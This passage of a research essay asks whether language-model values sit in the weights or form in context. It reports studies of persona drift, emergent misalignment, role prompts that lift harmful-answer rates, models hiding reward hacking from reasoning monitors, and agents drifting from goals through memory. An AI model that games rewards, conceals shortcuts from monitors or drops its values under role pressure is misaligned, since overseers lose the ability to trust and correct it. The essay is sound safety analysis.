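The axis also closely matched the main way the roles differed. Reviewers and consultants were near the assistant's end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were near the other. Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers pushed the activations of two base models towards the assistant's end, the models were more likely to describe themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This fits with URIAL, where a short prompt was enough to make a base model act like an assistant.

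Without an assigned role, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of a set of harmful questions. Roles chosen to make them comply raised this to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent. For these questions, a few sentences of context largely cancelled the refusals the models had learned in post-training, though these models were small compared with the leading ones.

The researchers also tested roles that nobody had chosen for this purpose. They gave a model one of the 275 roles with an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The model gave harmful answers in the second turn more often when its first answer was further from the assistant's end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was only part of the explanation, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

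This suggested a way to protect the trained behaviour, which the researchers call activation capping. If h is the activations, v is the axis (scaled to length one) and τ is the lowest score allowed, the method makes the change

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the current score is 2, the formula adds 3v and brings the score up to 5. A score of 7 stays as it is. Applying the formula to several layers at once in two of the models reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without worsening the models' results on tests of ability.

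Like roles, examples in a context can override trained behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025) found that narrow examples of bad conduct can make a model behave badly across many subjects. Fine-tuning on bad examples can have a similar effect, and this effect may depend on the context. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models whose fine-tuning data included recipes for poisonous fish misbehaved more often when the prompt had a maritime theme.

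Long contexts can also weaken safety training, and *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) suggests that prolonged exposure to negative stories may affect a model's moral reasoning even when nobody asks for anything harmful.

### Erosion over long interactions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions before and after a task. Some models debated another model for up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. Others read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did research online. The researchers also measured actions by having the models choose between tools, where each choice implied a position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed.

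| Model | Debate, stated | Debate, acted | Reading, stated | Reading, acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |

When the other model used facts to persuade it, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 per cent of cases. The test used risky requests that one model had agreed to help with and the other had refused. The answers were therefore already close calls, and the result doesn't mean that GPT-5 would give up most of its opinions in a conversation. The changes were not always for the worse, because Claude often refused such requests, which made it more likely to convince the other model that they might be harmful.

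The models' stated opinions consistently moved towards the politics of the text they had read. Noise would not explain that pattern, though it may account for some of the smaller changes, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. The cause seems to be the overall slant of the material more than particular arguments. In a smaller test, Grok 4 changed its position in 90 per cent of cases after conservative texts, and the figure was the same when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. The results for DeepSeek were less clear, because blanking out sentences sometimes raised the figure and sometimes lowered it.

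Changes in stated opinions were only loosely related to changes in actions. In debates, GPT-5 changed its stated opinions more often than its actions, and Claude did the reverse. Stated opinions mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. The method of persuasion affected how often opinions changed but had no significant effect on actions. Because the percentages are totals, they don't show whether a model changed its actions on the same questions where it had changed its opinion.

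Lu and colleagues tracked the activations of their three models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The activations stayed near the assistant's end of the axis during conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts, but it did not do so when its activations were capped.

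The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. The drift therefore did not build up steadily over the conversation. A model that has drifted in an emotional conversation might return to its usual behaviour if the user asks for help with a spreadsheet.

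In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer interactions, using records of 57 real programming sessions. They copied a session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. In a typical change, a model asked for its favourite programming language said "Python" instead of explaining that it has no preferences. Another model scored how assistant-like the answers were, from 0 to 3. In one long session, 17 of the 23 models tested lost at least 0.3 points.

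As in the debates, most of the change was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions, and it declined slightly after that. Compaction made almost no difference, but inserting a short exchange that reminded the model how to behave largely restored its usual manner. A reminder of the same form that didn't mention the assistant's identity worked equally well for restoring the required answer format.

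The measured size of the effect depends on who does the scoring. When Ding and colleagues used judges from five families of models, the judges disagreed about whether there was any average drift at all, and their combined scores showed a drift of about 1 per cent of the scale. Naming a favourite programming language also doesn't show that a model has given up a value. The study is good evidence that real work changes a model's manner, which a separate count of words and phrases confirmed, but weak evidence that it erodes a model's priorities.

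### Which values hold

Some values change more easily than others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered an international survey. They also tested how the models' answers changed when a prompt described economic hardship, social expectations, a hierarchy or a risk to the community. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed the most. Universalism and benevolence, the two values most concerned with the good of others, hardly changed.

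But a value that holds under pressure from circumstances can still change in response to a direct instruction. When the researchers deliberately tried to shift each value in two small models, a prompt was enough to shift benevolence, while power required fine-tuning.

Written reasoning made the models somewhat steadier. It reduced their response to economic, social and hierarchical pressure by 10 to 14 per cent, but increased their response to risk by 13 per cent. It also shifted their values slightly, mostly towards hedonism and achievement.

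Newer and larger models are not always more stable. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model family's values become more concentrated with each generation, and their plots from GPT-2 to GPT-5 support this, but their figures for recent models show no steady trend. The spread of answers was 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for GPT-5, and the widest in their main comparison was 0.480, for Claude Opus 4.6. Kovač and colleagues found that larger Qwen models kept to their roles better, but those models had also trained on more text, and Llama 2 models were unstable at almost every size. In *ContextEcho*, neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted how much it drifted. When Ding and colleagues added models from 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, more than any model in the original study, while GPT-6 hardly drifted and Claude Fable 5.1 was in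 between.

Developers' own reports focus on harmful requests. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model overall handles such requests about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6. In conversations, it tends to raise concerns earlier than previous models did about where a request is leading.

A long conversation can also give a model reason to be more careful, because something the user said earlier may change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary. In May 2026 OpenAI described a system that gives ChatGPT short safety summaries of relevant earlier context, so far only for cases involving self-harm or harm to others. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses in OpenAI's tests rose by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide or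 self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of possible harm to others.

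## Are a model's values in its weights or formed in its context?

A model's weights determine how it behaves in each context, so every value it acts on depends on both its weights and its context. The distinction between the two also depends partly on how one describes the model, because one can rewrite a context's effect on an answer as a temporary change to the weights. A more useful question is how much the values that actually steer a model's choices vary across contexts, and what makes them change.

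Two hypothetical models, Steady and Pliable, answer buyers' questions for an estate agency. The agency's handbook fills the first page of the context, and the files on one house mention a leaking roof. Steady tells the buyer about the leak 95 per cent of the time, whatever the handbook recommends. Pliable does so 95 per cent of the time if the handbook praises candour, but only 5 per cent if it praises closing sales. An agency whose handbook praises candour could not tell the two models apart. Pliable gets its priorities from the context, but its habit of taking them from the first page is in its weights. Further training could turn either model into the other.

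If Pliable hides the leak because it is playing a ruthless salesman, the role-play makes no difference to the buyer. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) notes that whether a model is acting for itself or only role-playing starts to look moot once it can send emails. A role's priorities are operative while they steer the model's choices. If the model talks like a ruthless salesman but still mentions the leak, those priorities are merely expressed.

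### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence that weights can carry values across contexts was found by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what people want from the model.

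In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o malicious on unrelated questions, but training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

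Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a reasoning model when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so the model had no malicious text to copy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something the model already represented. The misalignment was easy to reverse in their tests. Training GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5 per cent.

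Most of these tests consisted of questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so they measured expressed values. In a separate experiment, models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, which is closer to a change in operative values.

The breadth of the effect also depends on the context. *Conditional misalignment* reports experiments that mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. But the figure was 25 per cent when the instructions told it to write its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding tasks. Training a model on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not remove this effect either, so the quick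 recovery that Wang and colleagues saw may be less complete than it looked. Such a model is more like Pliable than Steady, because training has stored two sets of priorities and a rule for switching between them.

### Training a character on purpose

Developers also try to put values into the weights deliberately. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its general-access Claude models to have. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document in training to generate examples and rank responses. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values that was not in its instructions. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the text was part of training. The recitation shows that the weights had stored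 the words, but not that the model acts on the values they describe.

A test in *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), comes closer to measuring how training affects preferences. In the test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means a simple question about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants of the test, the model before post-training typically gave the two results equal chances.

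The preference must therefore come from post-training, and it affects text that the assistant is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have preferences, it may have learned to predict that events go the way the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and the coin flip had no real consequences.

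Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, measured the effects of a method that anyone can inspect. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one. A large model answered questions with these statements in its context, and the researchers trained three small models to prefer its answers to their own. Each small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too. The training moved the character from the large model's context into the small models' weights, much as context distillation does.

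To avoid relying on what the models said about themselves, the researchers told each one to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which. Another model then guessed the chosen trait from the answer. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rate about 150 traits, with the kind of rating used for chess players. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same characters. Prompts designed to break the characters were also less effective against trained characters than against those created by instructions alone.

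Many of these traits affect how a model speaks more than what it prioritizes. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the casual, caring and poetic versions of one model all declined to help, in different tones. The results show that training can make a character more stable, but they are weaker evidence about what a model would do when its values conflict.

### One network, many characters

The case for context starts from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text by every kind of writer. In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, a writer known as Janus argued that a language model is a simulator that can produce many characters, rather than an agent with its own goals or a machine for following orders or answering questions. On this view, the characters can have goals but the simulator has none, and the context determines which character appears. The blog Astral Codex Ten later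 explained the idea to a wider audience.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has normally picked one, but a model may say so without having picked one and then make up answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object several times from the same point in the game, the model may name a different object each time. Shanahan and colleagues think a model holds its character in the same way, as a range of possibilities that each new line of dialogue narrows. They conclude that it is "role-play all the way down", with no true self behind the characters.

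Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models before post-training, which makes one character far more likely than the rest. As they foresaw, a reasoning model playing the guessing game can now write down an object privately and keep to it.

In the persona selection model that Marks and colleagues describe, pretraining teaches the network many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, as the default. Both the weights and the context help select the character. Training on insecure code makes the Assistant malicious because careless or ill-meaning people are the most likely to write such code unasked. If the user explicitly requests insecure code in the training examples, the same code is no longer evidence of malice, and the broad misalignment mostly disappears. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school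 play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

Other evidence also suggests that the Assistant draws on familiar characters. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Nothing in training would plausibly have rewarded that answer, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

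Some results fit the account less well. *Conditional misalignment* reports that models trained on examples of bad behaviour that the prompt requested can still misbehave when later instructions merely resemble that request, even if those instructions mean the opposite. If the model were working out what sort of person would behave this way, the meaning should matter more than the wording. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and expect that much longer post-training could create goals that belong to no character.

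### Where prompts and training meet

If prompts and fine-tuning both select characters, they should change some of the same activations. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with what they called persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as evil or flattery. To find one, researchers run the same questions with instructions that encourage the trait and with instructions that discourage it, then subtract one average from the other:

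v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 1) for kind ones. The vector would be (2, 0), so the first number would track the trait and the second would be irrelevant to it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two uses. Researchers can monitor a trait by measuring how far new activations lie along the vector, or they can change it by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector as the model runs:

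h ← h + αv

With α = −0.5, the activations (3, 4) become (2, 4). A negative α suppresses the trait and a positive one strengthens it, so steering can test for causation as well as correlation.

The Assistant Axis comes from the same kind of subtraction. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It answered with the name of the Alibaba laboratory that built it, but when they steered it away from the assistant's end of the axis, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo.

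According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that instructions, examples in the context and fine-tuning data can all move activations along the same persona vectors. Wang and colleagues found something similar by training a second network to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and looking for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. The most influential, which they called the toxic persona, was also active on quotations from disreputable characters in ordinary text and on prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Steering towards this feature made the original model malicious, and steering away from it restored the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features in four other models to web documents about villains and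 domination.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a formula for how prompts and steering combine. In their account, a model's behaviour reflects the odds it gives to a character, and the logarithm of those odds is a sum:

log odds = starting value + effect of steering + evidence from the context

The evidence from N examples grows in proportion to N raised to a power below 1, so each example adds less than the one before. Suppose the log odds start at −6 and N examples add 2√N. After 4 examples the log odds are −2, a probability of 12 per cent. The probability is 50 per cent after 9 examples and 88 per cent after 16. If steering adds 2, the model reaches 50 per cent after only 4 examples. A small change in the number of examples or the amount of steering can therefore cause a sudden change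 in character. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers from a psychopath, a narcissist and three other characters. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's answers at steering strengths not used to fit the formula. The model only had to say whether it would make certain statements, so this result also concerns expressed values.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning and prompting are fundamentally different. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models prompted with either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. For a large set of ordinary user prompts, they measured how evil the answers were and how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from those of the fine-tuning data.

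| Source of the behaviour | Average evil score (out of 100) | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples | 17.5 | +0.43 |

On average, the fine-tuned models became less evil as prompts became less like their training data, which is not what we would expect if they had simply turned into an evil character. But individual models differed widely. With the evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma.

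Li and colleagues also found that different training data can produce different misalignment directions. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. So no single direction controls bad character. Prompts and training can change the same activations, but fine-tuning also makes the change depend on the kind of prompt. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning partly predict which answers will become misaligned.

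### What would correspond to human drives?

Human genes supply drives such as hunger, fear and attachment to caregivers, along with ways of learning such as imitation. Most specific commitments, such as loyalty to a football club or love for a particular sister, come from experience rather than genes, though drives help determine which ones form. A child who finds warmth and approval at her grandfather's chapel may come to love its hymns and keep singing them long after he has died.

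If the lifetime analogy holds for values, the weights should contain something like drives, and specific commitments should form in the context. Trained preferences are one candidate for the drives. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, the model always changed the subject, even though the text was not formatted as a conversation. Like hunger, this aversion persists across very different situations. But it is as specific as an adult's moral rule, whereas a drive is general and can develop into specific commitments.

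Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that is closer to a drive. If a company trained a model to keep users talking, the network might learn to switch between characters until it found one that a user liked. The system would then pursue attention even though none of its characters wanted it. This would be a general tendency in the weights that shapes which values appear in a session.

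The lever experiment is a real but much simpler example. Training gave the network a general tendency to seek reward, and within each episode it came to prefer a lever it had no reason to prefer at the start. But that preference is only a means to the reward, and a well-trained network would drop it if the lever stopped giving rewards. The child's love of hymns, by contrast, has lasted beyond whatever first rewarded it. Nobody has shown that a model with frozen weights forms commitments that become independent of the original reward.

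Models also represent human drives without having them. Pretraining can teach a model how a hungry character behaves without giving it anything that works like hunger. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", although the network has no need for sugar.

### Acquiring a value or selecting one

A context selects a value if it makes a priority the model could already represent guide the model's choices. If the priority is new to the model, the model acquires the value instead. Most of the evidence so far points to selection, which resembles task recognition. A single example about renewable energy was enough to make an untuned Llama 2 respond safely to harmful requests, and the toxic persona was active on ordinary text about disreputable people.

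A value can also come partly from the weights and partly from the context. For example, a context could make a model loyal to an invented guild by attaching a familiar value to a new object, much as models attach new labels to distinctions they already know. Many human commitments form in a similar way. A person who loves their sister applies an inherited capacity for attachment to someone their genes could not have specified. The analogy with human learning therefore doesn't require every value formed in a context to be entirely new.

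The formula by Bigelow and colleagues fits well, but that doesn't settle whether models can go further, because the same general kind of inference also described two kinds of regression networks that Raventós and colleagues trained. Some could only choose between familiar rules, while others, after more varied training, could find new ones.

A similar experiment could separate selection from acquisition for values. Researchers would train small models on records of choices by characters who care about both honesty and kindness, but to different degrees. A character with weight w on honesty tells a hurtful truth when

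w × (importance of honesty) > (1 − w) × (importance of kindness)

Suppose every character in training has a w of either 0.9 or 0.1. The researchers freeze the model, show it many choices by a character whose w is 0.6, and then give it a new case in which honesty has an importance of 2 and kindness 4. The new character would spare the person's feelings, since 1.2 is less than 1.6. A model that can only select would pick the closer of the two training characters, with a w of 0.9, and tell the truth, since 1.8 is more than 0.4. Repeating the experiment with increasing numbers of training characters would show how much variety a model needs before it can acquire a new balance.

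A harder version would test a priority that no one in the training text holds, such as a preference for objects with an odd number of previous owners. The context would show hundreds of choices by people with this preference but never state the preference, and the model would then buy supplies for an unrelated project. The researchers would check whether the model gives up money or quality for the preference, and whether it drops the preference when told that a game is over. These checks would help distinguish a value from rule-following. The researchers would also run the test with a familiar value, such as thrift, for comparison.

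Researchers could use steering to check whether the context gave the model a new value or only selected a familiar one. Before the session, they would find directions in the model's activations for as many familiar values as possible, and during the session they would remove any movement along those directions. If the context had only selected a familiar value, the model's new preference should mostly disappear. If the preference survived and still guided choices unlike those in the examples, that would be good evidence that the model had acquired it.

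## What follows for AI alignment if values form in context?

Alignment means making AI systems act on the goals and values people want them to have. Developers do most of this before release, by training a model and testing it. If a model's priorities also depend on its experience during use, it may pass those tests but act on different priorities after working for a long time.

### The argument for worry

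The argument has three steps:

1. **Training shapes a learner.** What the model does after release depends partly on what it learns there.
2. **The learner settles its priorities from experience in use.** Instructions, documents, other people and its own earlier actions all influence what it tries to achieve.
3. **Tests on short contexts miss what it becomes.** They examine the model before it has had that experience.

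There is good evidence that training can produce a learner. Networks with frozen weights learn which lever gives more reward, and recent language models work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The evidence that context can give a model new priorities is more mixed. Roles, debates and reading all change the values that models express, and sometimes their actions too, but in most cases the context seems to have brought out a character the model already knew. The difference may not matter much for safety, since a model that plays a familiar villain can do as much harm as one with a new motive.

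Agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, give more direct evidence. *Technical Report* (2025) measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions, over more than 100,000 tokens. Some agents met competing goals in their surroundings, and others first had to pursue a different goal as a means to the main one. All of them tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and something pushed them towards another goal. The drift seems to occur partly because agents copy patterns in their context more as it grows, which is closer to habit than to a change of values.

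Newer agents keep to their assigned goals more reliably. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation kept to that goal well under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too instead of correcting course. A company could create this situation by accident if it hands a half-finished job from a cheap model to a better one.

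Many safety tests use short contexts. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a study of Google's models, reduced the auditing tool Petri to single prompts that each posed a dilemma. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents with different amounts of padding in their contexts, and refusal rates changed unpredictably, rising in some models and falling in others at the same length. Models with context windows of one or two million tokens also lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks. Some may therefore have been safer in long contexts only because they were less competent, and that protection will disappear as models improve.

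But even a long test can miss a problem if it uses the wrong kind of context, and that may be a bigger gap in these tests than length. In the programming sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, most of the change was present a tenth of the way through. GPT-4o trained mostly on insecure code did well on the standard questions but much worse when given a one-line instruction to write its answer as a Python string.

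### The argument for optimism

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files after six hours of work. Unlike researchers studying a person's childhood, its developers can read everything the agent read, go back to any earlier point, change one message and run the session again.

Copying also makes rare behaviour easier to measure. If developers rerun the last hour 300 times from the same saved point and the agent never deletes the files, the true rate from that point is probably below 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 runs without a deletion would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A psychologist studying whether a particular quarrel made someone cruel can observe that person's life only once.

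Developers can also correct a model's conduct at any point in a session. Natural selection acts on a genome only through how whole lives turn out, in surviving offspring. A kindness at 30 or a lie at 45 has no effect on later genomes unless it changes that outcome. In reinforcement learning, developers can choose weights w that maximise

E[ Σₜ cₜ r(hₜ, aₜ) ]

where r grades the action aₜ that follows the history hₜ, and cₜ sets how much step t counts. Imagine an agent that takes 1,000 actions and at action 940 reports that a failed check has passed. If the only reward is for a program that runs at the end, training may strengthen the false report along with everything else. A grader who notices the report can give that action a low grade, and developers can raise cₜ for late actions if that is where trouble tends to start.

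Developers benefit from this advantage only if they use it. If they reward only the final result, training resembles selection on whole lives more than it has to. Training sessions also need to be long enough to cover how the model will be used. Selection against the gene for Huntington's disease is weak because the disease usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50, after many carriers have had children. Similarly, if training sessions stop at 100,000 tokens and users' sessions run to a million, developers never grade the model's behavior in the last nine tenths of a session.

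Quintin Pope has a more general reason for doubting that we can predict trouble with AI from human evolution. Genes mostly set up a brain's ways of learning and its sources of reward, and each person then learns particular behaviours from the world they grow up in. A network's trained weights can specify behaviours much more directly. People today use contraception, which does nothing for their genes, but they are new people who learned in the modern world, rather than people whom evolution trained in an ancestral world and then moved. Developers, by contrast, release the same network that they trained. They can also decide how often to check and correct it during training, whereas human brains, by Pope's rough estimate, take billions of learning steps for each step of evolution.

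Pope's objection is a strong argument against treating human history as a forecast. It is less reassuring about contexts, because weights can encode a bad habit as directly as a good one. For example, Pliable, the hypothetical estate agent's model, has weights that make it take its priorities from the first page of the handbook.

A later exchange about Pope's argument concerned what counts as a lifetime for a model that reasons at length. It could be a single chain of reasoning or all the chains the model writes during training. If it is a single chain, developers can adjust the weights based on the chain's contents, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The next chain also starts from weights that already represent human values. If the lifetime is all of training, the important learning happens while developers are still grading the model. Both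 answers are encouraging about the period before release. After release, an ordinary session changes no weights and usually gets no grades, so developers depend much more on being able to read the session.

### How much does a readable context reveal?

A model may find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as rewriting a test so that a broken program passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's written reasoning can catch reward hacking far better than watching only its actions and outputs.

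That works only while the model mentions its shortcuts in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Hacking-related terms in its reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

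Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent over the same run. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion, every 100 at the start became 126, and the silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while the reasoning came to look much cleaner. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

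The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures are weak evidence of how often Gemini 4 Argon hides anything. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. Google could also detect the unmentioned ones from the solutions, because they left traces in the code. A change in the model's priorities may leave no such trace until the model has an unusual opportunity to act on them.

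The accident shows that two reasons for optimism can conflict. Developers can read a model's context and correct what happens in it, but correcting the written reasoning can make it less informative. Grading actions is safer in this respect, although it might also teach the model to explain its actions differently. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

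Some models are also better than others at controlling what they write there. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news if the tests behind the report can detect silent cheating as well as cheating that models write about.

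Even an honest text reveals only part of what a model has learned from it. Researchers could read every line of a session and still not know which one changed the model, because its response to each line is in its activations, which are much harder to interpret than the text.

### Models that keep learning

In February 2026 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Dario Amodei how fixed the alignment of millions of interacting AI agents would be. Amodei answered that current agents have fixed weights, so each is like the same person facing many situations, and "the alignment is a constant thing". He said agents that learned on the job would bring new alignment problems. He doubted that such learning was necessary and suggested that avoiding it, perhaps under an international agreement, might be one way to keep AI safe.

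Fixed weights make testing easier, but they hold constant only how the model responds to a given context, so its behavior can still differ between contexts. Pliable's weights never change, yet it hides the leaking roof in one agency and mentions it in another. Notes that pass between sessions make tests even less reliable, since the model now meets situations that its own earlier sessions helped to create.

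Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) argues that a new belief can change how someone applies a value they already hold. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring about animals any more than before. Similarly, a model trained to be honest and helpful to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, store that conclusion, and apply its old values quite differently. Without memory, it would have to reach the conclusion again in every session.

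Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how a rare motive might become common in this way. Suppose a model occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems and sometimes leaves a note about this in a memory that later sessions read. Motives that concern the distant future are more likely to spread because they give the model a reason to influence later sessions. If one session in 1,000 writes such a note, and each note leads on average to 1.2 similar notes in the next round of sessions, the share of sessions writing one would reach about 24 per cent after 30 rounds if growth did not slow. An audit before release would have found almost nothing. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knew of no clear example.

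Experiments have already found a simpler kind of harm from memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gave agents records of their past successes and failures. In one set of tests, some models acted unsafely with this memory, though none did without it. Agents also began to reward hack during use. A customer service agent could innocently learn to offer refunds nobody had asked for if its records showed that refunds led to good ratings. In a longer run, an agent's safety stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60, so the agent would have passed a check at round 50.

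Drift can also be gradual. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions with nothing unusual at any single step. It cites simulations by Lam and colleagues, who modeled drift as a random process and found significant changes after about 1,000 interactions, which the survey treats as only a rough estimate. In a random walk with a typical step of 0.03, the typical distance from the start after 1,000 steps is √1,000 × 0.03, or about 0.95. Comparing a model with the original would reveal a change of that size, but comparing it with its state the day before would not.

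If a model's weights keep changing, the model in use is no longer the one its developers tested. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Stephanie Chan argued that widespread use of such continually changing agents would pose major challenges, because many evaluation and alignment methods assume one static base model. In work described in the same talk, Chan and colleagues tested whether in-context learning reduces forgetting by helping a network identify its current task, so that updates change the weights more selectively. A network that could do this might also be less likely to overwrite its safety training while learning something unrelated.

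Another approach limits the updates directly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) states the aim as

minimise the loss on new data, subject to drift ≤ δ

where δ is the largest acceptable loss of safety. The researchers measure drift by nudging the model's weights in several directions and testing how safe it remains. Doing this throughout training would be expensive, so they instead try to filter out the examples that speed up drift. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples that scored high on their gradient measure, small changes to its weights were enough to make its safety collapse.

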